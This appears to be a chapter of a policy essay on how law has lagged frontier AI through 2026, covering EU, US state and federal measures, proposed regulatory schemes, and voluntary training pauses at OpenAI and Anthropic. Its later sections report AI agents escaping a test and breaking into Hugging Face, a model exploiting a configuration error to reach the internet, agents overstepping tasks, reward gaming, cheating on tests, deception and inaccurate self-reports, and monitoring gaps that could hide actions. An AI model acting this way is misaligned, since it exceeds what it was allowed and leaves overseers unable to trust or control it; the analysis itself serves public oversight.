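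## How quickly law has followed frontier AI

OpenAI's directors have to judge how much risk is acceptable partly because, as of early December 2026, no legislature had set a limit on the chance of catastrophe a developer may take. Several legislatures had passed laws about frontier AI, but some took years to reach enforcement and others had not yet taken effect. A company in this position needs to know whether a rule is coming or whether a government has already considered one and rejected it.

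### Why rules arrive late

Officials may lack the technical knowledge to write a rule. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a technical deficit, in which legislatures and regulators struggle to turn a general aim into technical requirements quickly. An official can easily write that a model must not help anyone make a pathogen, but she also needs a test that shows whether it does. Many of the people who could design that test work for the developers.

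This ignorance can continue after a law is in force. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said companies' incident reports had not given her officials a full picture. The officials had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their AI agents had been doing.

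Legislation also takes time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the act entered into force in August 2024. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. California has moved faster. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that his bill SB 53 would now cover the largest AI developers, and the developers' duties began less than six months later. But Wiener had been trying to pass such a law since early 2024, and experts convened by the governor had already done much of the preparation.

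Enforcement usually starts later than enactment, sometimes for good reasons. Companies need time to comply, and a law that requires audits achieves little without competent auditors. To prepare for such audits, California adopted two laws in September 2026, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence.

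Borders cause a separate problem that waiting doesn't solve. The European Union can fine a developer or keep its model off the European market. A developer that never sells the model in Europe has less to fear from either measure, but the model could still cause an epidemic there.

A similar difficulty arose in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubted whether the Act applied. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the European market. On that reading, the law protects people only after a model has escaped,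 which may be too late if a single escape could cause a catastrophe.

### The laws and their dates

The main measures in Europe and the United States stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Measure | Proposal | Enactment | Duties and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | None (veto in September 2024) | Audits would have begun in January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | July 2025, in its frontier AI form | September 2025 | Duties since January 2026 |
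| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021, without rules for these models | In force August 2024 | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | Duties from December 2027 and August 2028, after a delay |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | In effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | Audits from January 2028 |

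SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only large and expensive models although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, is narrower. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened it. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition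 of catastrophic risk refers to harms such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The law soon missed an important case. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for reporting. Wiener, who wrote the law, said that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill.

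The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the escaped agents in early November. Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with such requests and that formal investigations could follow.

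The European Union has also postponed part of the act. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed similar duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready in time.

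The same amending law banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about four months after the law entered into force, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Legislators can evidently move faster when the victims are visible and hardly anyone defends the product, whereas a small risk of an epidemic has no visible victims until one occurs.

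### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but some members of Congress and the Trump administration had tried to stop the states from making their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

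An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make the law harder for the state to keep. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws of this kind. In November the Justice Department announced a broader task force to take over the work of its earlier one, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

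Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws on frontier AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that after the Democrats won both houses in the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

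Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argues that companies need one consistent standard because state laws can conflict and small firms find it hard to comply with them all. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep their powers over matters such as fraud and children's safety, but thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For the risk of an engineered epidemic, then, the two mainly disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. If Congress replaces Illinois's law with a national one, a larger electorate will have made the decision, but if it overrides the law without replacing it, it will have lengthened the law's lag behind frontier AI.

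### The White House Accord

The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

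*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) lists four layers of checks that the companies promised. Internal controls monitor each model during training and use, and an internal team verifies that the controls work. An outside auditor then tests the controls independently, and a committee of independent directors reviews the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

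At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This approach has the advantage of speed. If the companies keep to the agreement, their auditors will start about a year before Illinois requires any. But the auditors will check whether a company's controls work as intended, not decide whether the public should bear the remaining risk.

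The Accord may acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. For example, if a developer skipped an audit that all its competitors carried out, a court might treat this as evidence of carelessness. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

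In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 2027. The force also told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

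### When a government considers a rule and declines it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after hearing from both sides, so the bill's defeat was a decision rather than a failure to act in time. By Heath and Norman's argument about industry-wide duties, a company that still took on the duty he rejected would be overruling officials.

There is a good case for treating a refusal to regulate as the public's own weighing of the interests. A public body that can approve regulation but not reject it has no real authority over the question. Voters may reasonably want a cancer drug sooner and accept a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. Friedman's complaint about people who lose a vote and then turn to companies would apply here.

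Legislators whose AI bills fail can also reintroduce them. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Fiefia that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia won 69.5 per cent of the vote in a primary against a sitting senator, and he plans to bring the bill back.

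In November more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. Both this poll and the primary result suggest that politicians who refuse to regulate AI may lose votes for it. But they are little evidence of what voters think about catastrophic risk, because many things affect a primary and people may dislike data centres because of their electricity bills.

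However, someone who rejects a bill may still accept the duty behind it. Newsom objected to the way SB 1047 chose which models to cover, and he signed a different safety law a year later. He never decided that a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe was acceptable, and in 2024 he could not have considered an attack that happened in 2026. If a developer's tests reveal a danger that officials did not know about when they rejected a rule, the developer can't assume the officials would have accepted that danger.

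The Trump administration's support for "self-policing" is harder to classify. It has repeatedly rejected calls for broad federal legislation, so it isn't merely slow. But it hasn't compared the cancer drug with the epidemic and chosen one. It has left that choice to the companies, which is the arrangement Heath objects to. Even if this counts as delegation, which is common among public bodies, the administration hasn't weighed the danger itself, because it hasn't said how much danger is too much. A developer could fairly say that the government had chosen not to stop it, but not that the public had judged the risk to be worth taking, and the Bolivian farmer had no part in the choice.

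### Eighteen months of AI progress

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 about 18 months before its audits begin. One way to judge how much AI could change in that time is by the time horizon, a measure used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every four months.

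At that rate, the length of the tasks models can do would double four and a half times in 18 months, a factor of about 23. If the best models could do 16-hour tasks when the governor signed the law, they could do tasks of about 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, when the audits begin.

This extrapolates a trend that may not continue. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. If the doubling time were seven months, roughly the average that METR found for 2019 to 2025, the increase would be about sixfold rather than 23-fold. And a model that can do 23 times as much accounting is not necessarily 23 times as dangerous. Still, with either increase, a law that named particular tests in July 2026 would probably need new ones by January 2028. A law that required a competent auditor to look for whatever dangers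 were then current would stay useful for longer.

### Why an early rule can be worse than a late one

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In the earlier release example, a rule requiring several more months of testing would cost the developer $2 billion. If the tests reliably caught the danger and the developer then fixed it, the rule would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. If they caught it only one time in ten, the rule would prevent only $1 billion. The rule is worthwhile only if the tests have at least a one in five chance of catching the danger, and a legislature that waited a year might learn which tests are that reliable.

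A poor rule can also get in the way of better ones. Safety engineers may spend their time on forms that help nobody, and officials who think they have dealt with the problem may stop looking for it. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Fiefia's bill in Utah all use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, none of the three will cover them until legislatures amend the threshold.

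However, legislatures can correct their mistakes. Colorado and the European Union both changed their AI laws before the main duties took effect. Such corrections may not always be improvements, since the privacy group EPIC said that Colorado's new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Still, when the possible harm is irreversible, as with an epidemic, there is a strong reason to accept some imperfect rules early, especially if they are cheap and easy to change.

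Disclosure rules fit this description fairly well. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But disclosure rules also have to require the right information. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 700 agents and still fell below California's reporting threshold. If companies have to report only worse incidents than that, the state will get much of its evidence after people have been hurt.

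### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose a way to update technical rules without waiting for a legislature. The government would set an outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private companies as regulators, and AI developers would have to buy regulation from one of them. Each regulator would choose its own methods and could write requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome.

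If researchers found a better way to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a private regulator could start using it within weeks, because the official goal would stay the same. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among regulators to encourage investment in such methods. They also expect a private regulator to obtain licences in many countries, which could make it easier to regulate across borders. Bolivia, for example, could recognise tests done in California without building its own laboratory.

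The proposal keeps the weighing of interests with the state. Hadfield and Clark say that trade-offs between innovation and people's safety involve values, and that letting industry bodies settle them creates a "democratic deficit". Their view is close to Heath's, and they cite Hussain and Moriarty's criticism of companies that make public policy. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy regulatory services under the proposal, so he has an interest in how strict the regulators would be.

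The scheme works best when the government can measure the outcome. Officials can count car accidents, but a private regulator that allowed a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would usually look as successful as one that prevented it. The government would have to judge the regulators in some other way, such as secretly giving them models with known dangerous abilities and counting how many they caught.

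Developers might also choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The temptation to be lenient could be greater in frontier AI, because a regulator would have only four or five possible customers and losing one could badly hurt its business. Officials could reduce this temptation by assigning developers to regulators, but that would remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve regulators' methods.

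The scheme also needs a statute before it can begin. Hadfield and Clark first released their proposal in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. Nearly seven years later, California had created its framework and register for auditors, but those auditors will check whether AI systems comply with state law rather than set their own requirements. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets won't suit every circumstance.

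### Compulsory catastrophe insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to find out how likely one is. The insurer can inspect the developer, charge more for risky conduct, fund safety research, or refuse cover. It can also change its terms whenever a policy comes up for renewal, without waiting for an official to rewrite a rule.

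Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect, and that they sometimes don't. Critics have documented insurers that charged too little to win customers, encouraged box-ticking, or helped policyholders hide information.

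Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance for catastrophes but not for routine losses. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, who would own it together as a mutual. Without competitors, it would have no reason to charge too little, and each developer would have a reason to care about the others' safety because it would share their losses. Trout would also bar developers from relying on an insurer owned by a single developer, since that developer would still bear its own risk. Owners of American nuclear plants have insured one another through a mutual since around the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although it covers damage to their plants and not harm to the public.

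When the possible harm is very large, insurers may not be able to cover enough of it for premiums to deter a risky release. Suppose the law required $1 trillion of cover in the release example. Releasing the model early would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a claim, so the fair price of the extra risk would be $100 million, well below the developer's $2 billion gain. For the extra premium to cancel that gain, the cover would have to reach $20 trillion, which is far more than the capital of all the world's reinsurers. Cover of $1 trillion would still encourage cheaper precautions. A test that halved the added risk would save $50 million in premiums, so the developer would run it if it cost less than that.

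Trout considers three further objections: that nobody knows how to price the risk, that insurers would lobby over the rules, and that compulsory insurance could replace safety regulation. The first seems the hardest to answer, because insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from and would face the same tenfold disagreement about the probability as everyone else. An insurer might still judge a developer's precautions better than officials could, if it had access to the developer's laboratories and its own money at stake. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and could profit from compulsory insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

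An insurer also counts only the harm it might have to pay for. If the Bolivian farmer's family could not realistically sue an American developer, her death would add nothing to the premium. A legislature could change this by making developers liable for harm abroad and giving foreign victims a simple way to claim, but it would then have to decide how much compensation to require for each death.

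## What AI companies did before binding rules arrived

While legislatures were writing, delaying or overriding rules for frontier AI, developers had to decide what to do with models that worried them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and OpenAI gave up a planned release. These cases show how much restraint developers exercised without a law, and who decided when it could end. We cannot tell from a handful of cases at two companies what the managers' motives were, though they may have included looking responsible before a share offering, or what would have happened if the companies had carried on.

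### The pauses of 2026

The companies held back mainly after models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, often during cybersecurity tests.

| Case | Main trigger | What stopped, and for how long | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, and a new model's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
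| OpenAI, September | A research model that reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in tests | The release planned for October | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Mostly, by 31 August |
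| Anthropic, autumn | Security and alignment work | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic announced no end date |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for example by passing a coding test. The model may also learn to earn the reward by cheating. According to Fortune (2026), both companies have pointed to this stage as a source of the problem.

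OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI kept smaller training runs and its products going during the pause. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level but that new safeguards made it safe enough to release.

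When OpenAI delayed its Astra model, it was mostly observing a limit in its own framework, which requires stronger safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold. But OpenAI wrote that framework itself, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting it. OpenAI also made the decision to delay itself, without waiting for authorisation. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

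OpenAI says the restraint brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. But two weeks is a short delay. If the extra testing in the earlier release example took five months and cost the developer $2 billion, two weeks at that rate would cost less than $200 million. A company that accepts a two-week delay might still refuse a year-long one.

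One of OpenAI's tests resembles the practical limits discussed earlier, which depend on something a developer can observe. The company gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left open a way to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. This is better evidence of safety than a general assurance, but OpenAI designed the test after an attack it already knew about, and a model that passes could still misbehave in some new way.

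### A second pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI announced another pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites during the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause must therefore have started around 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it.

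OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. The condition for resuming was again a limit, but meeting it depended on OpenAI's own confidence.

Outsiders could check only part of the work. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another group of evaluators, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this.

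On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, Astra, went beyond its assigned tasks without asking, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI had expected to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so giving up the release probably cost more than a short interruption in training.

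Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She also told reporters that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The first remark sounds like a limit and the second like balancing, but both descriptions can be true. Somebody at OpenAI had to weigh deception against usefulness to set the bar, much as legislators weigh deaths against journey times to set a speed limit. Jain didn't give a number for the bar in her remarks, so neither customers nor other people exposed to the risks could tell whether the next model had met the same one.

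### What Anthropic stopped

On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not have to stop work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, then disclosed that the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models gained access to real computer systems during tests.

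The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic never stopped all work on a model. Still, someone who heard only the first would have misjudged how worried the company was. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training so it had time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which it runs its models.

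Some of Anthropic's restraint came before the summer. In February it threw away three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. These limits are fairly practical, because a team can more easily tell whether it has repaired a faulty task than whether the world would gain from an earlier release.

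On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to him, quotes the announcement. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. This looks closer to balancing, since the company decided the improvements were worth the lost time, but it may also have had an internal standard to meet.

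In each of these cases the company itself chose what to stop and when to restart. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. A regulator could do little in the short run to make verification easier, but it could relieve the market pressure by making every developer meet the same standard.

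### The problem of pausing alone

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

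The change replaced a limit with a kind of balancing. Before, managers were supposed to ask whether they could control a model. Now they also had to compare the danger of continuing with the danger of letting a rival catch up. They cannot measure the second danger and have a financial reason to exaggerate it. The condition about the lead makes some sense, since a company six months ahead could stop for six weeks and still be in front. But it protects least when companies are level, which is probably when they are most tempted to neglect safety.

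Anthropic could always have revised the old policy, so the promise was never as firm as it sounded. It is also more honest for a company to openly withdraw a promise it doubts it can keep than to break it later. Anthropic still held back some work in the months after the change, so the promise was not the only thing restraining it. Nobody outside the company can tell, however, whether the old policy would have required a longer pause.

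OpenAI still promises to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The company itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable, and so whether the promise applies.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of when a developer or a country would want to pause AI development. The outcome for the model's two players depends on how far one is ahead of the other, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize. Both pause if they fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if the prize looks large enough. Between these outcomes is a situation the researchers call Trust, in which each would rather pause but fears that the other will not. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to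 overtake it.

Trust is fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a joint pause is worth 10 to each developer, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and pausing alone is worth nothing. A developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability p expects 10p from pausing, so it will pause only if p is above 60 per cent. Two developers that both want a joint pause may still race because each thinks the other is only 50 per cent likely to pause. A law, or an agreement that each could verify, would help by raising p, without changing what either wants.

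Amodei believes that restraint can spread without a law. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that after a few do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could work for developers that compete for the same engineers. Mowshowitz, who wrote the commentary, likes the mechanism but worries that recruits may name a practice because their new employer wants them to. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set its example, which encourages others to race too.

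Staff may also leave a company because they think it is going too fast. Freedman thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. In 2023 the threat of employees leaving defeated a board that wanted to restrain the company, but this time it may have pushed the company towards restraint. Whether employees' power to leave promotes safety or speed evidently depends on what they want and how much their shares are worth to them.

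Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry had no need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Separate decisions like this might be enough if every developer were as careful, but the risk to everyone depends heavily on the least careful developer, and a company that holds back its own model cannot make others do the same. Meta could have delayed the model after weighing the interests involved or because it was applying a limit, since a company may have safety concerns in either case.

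### Companies that asked for rules

In July 2026 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many staff joined the call for greater coordination on the pace of development. The company distinguishes pacing inside a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs government and industry to work together in a way others can check.

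Amodei developed the idea in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, under a waiver from competition law. Governments would also try to reach agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending, if possible, with a full pause. He wrote that regulation would be the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

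Amodei is making Heath and Norman's argument about industry-wide duties, and his own company would have to obey the result. His rivals mostly welcomed it, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that they did not endorse the whole plan. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote only, "Dario is right."

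OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The US and Chinese governments were less interested. According to The New Indian Express, Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

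The second part of the essay, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block training or release if it found the risk unacceptable. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors, so that people stayed involved.

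A rule like this would require every developer to wait for authorisation, and would address a weakness in the European rules, which generally exempt testing before a model reaches the market. However, a company can call for a regulator with the power to refuse without acting as though one already existed. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to resume, and the evaluators Amodei wants inside companies would report problems but could not, on their own, give permission on the public's behalf.

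A reasonable answer to Trump's question is that a careful company may want rules because they would stop careless rivals from undercutting it. In the invented example, a developer gets 10 from a joint pause and only 6 from a race, so self-interest alone would lead it to support a law that bound both sides. That is no reason to reject the law, but it makes a company's support for regulation weak evidence that it would hold back without a law.

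### What companies wanted in the main bills

Companies that ask for rules also try to shape them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic first asked for changes and, after legislators amended the bill, told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Heath's rule that companies should not oppose laws meant to correct market failures seems to count against the opponents, but they could reply that the bill was a bad way to correct such failures. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto.

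Anthropic later supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. So developers sometimes back state laws that bind them, though these three rely largely on disclosure or audits and none lets officials block a release. By June 2026 Anthropic had decided disclosure was no longer enough and called for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models.

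OpenAI has generally preferred one national standard. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of the many AI bills then before state legislatures. Its later call for mandatory national rules fits that aim, because a federal law could replace the state ones. Whether that would protect the public depends on whether the federal law is stronger than the laws it replaces. Amodei opposes broadly overriding state laws, according to Mowshowitz, and presents his five principles as a minimum.

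### Money for elections

People and companies with a stake in AI have also paid to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then, Meta had set aside about $65 million for state elections, according to The New York Times.

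These sums come to $210 million, with most of the 2026 campaign still ahead. That is a lot of money in politics but not for the industry. In the release example, the developer gains $2 billion by skipping tests, more than nine times that total. Avoiding a rule that prevented such releases year after year would be worth even more to a company.

This spending fits none of the three answers to a missing rule. A donor who helps to defeat the sponsor of a safety law, or to elect a supporter of safeguards, is trying to change who will authorise releases and on what terms. Anthropic's gift is open to that objection even if its policies are better. The two sides' donations do not cancel out. Legislators may learn that both camps can hurt them, while people who bear the risk and have no money to give remain easy to ignore. The Bolivian farmer also cannot lawfully donate, since American law bars foreign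 nationals from contributing to elections.

### When firms help to choose the judge

The division of moral labour works only if the judge is independent. If Heath's attorney had paid for the judge's election campaign and drafted the law he applied, the trial would no longer justify her partiality. Likewise, a developer that has weakened a safety law cannot excuse a dangerous release by saying it followed the rules.

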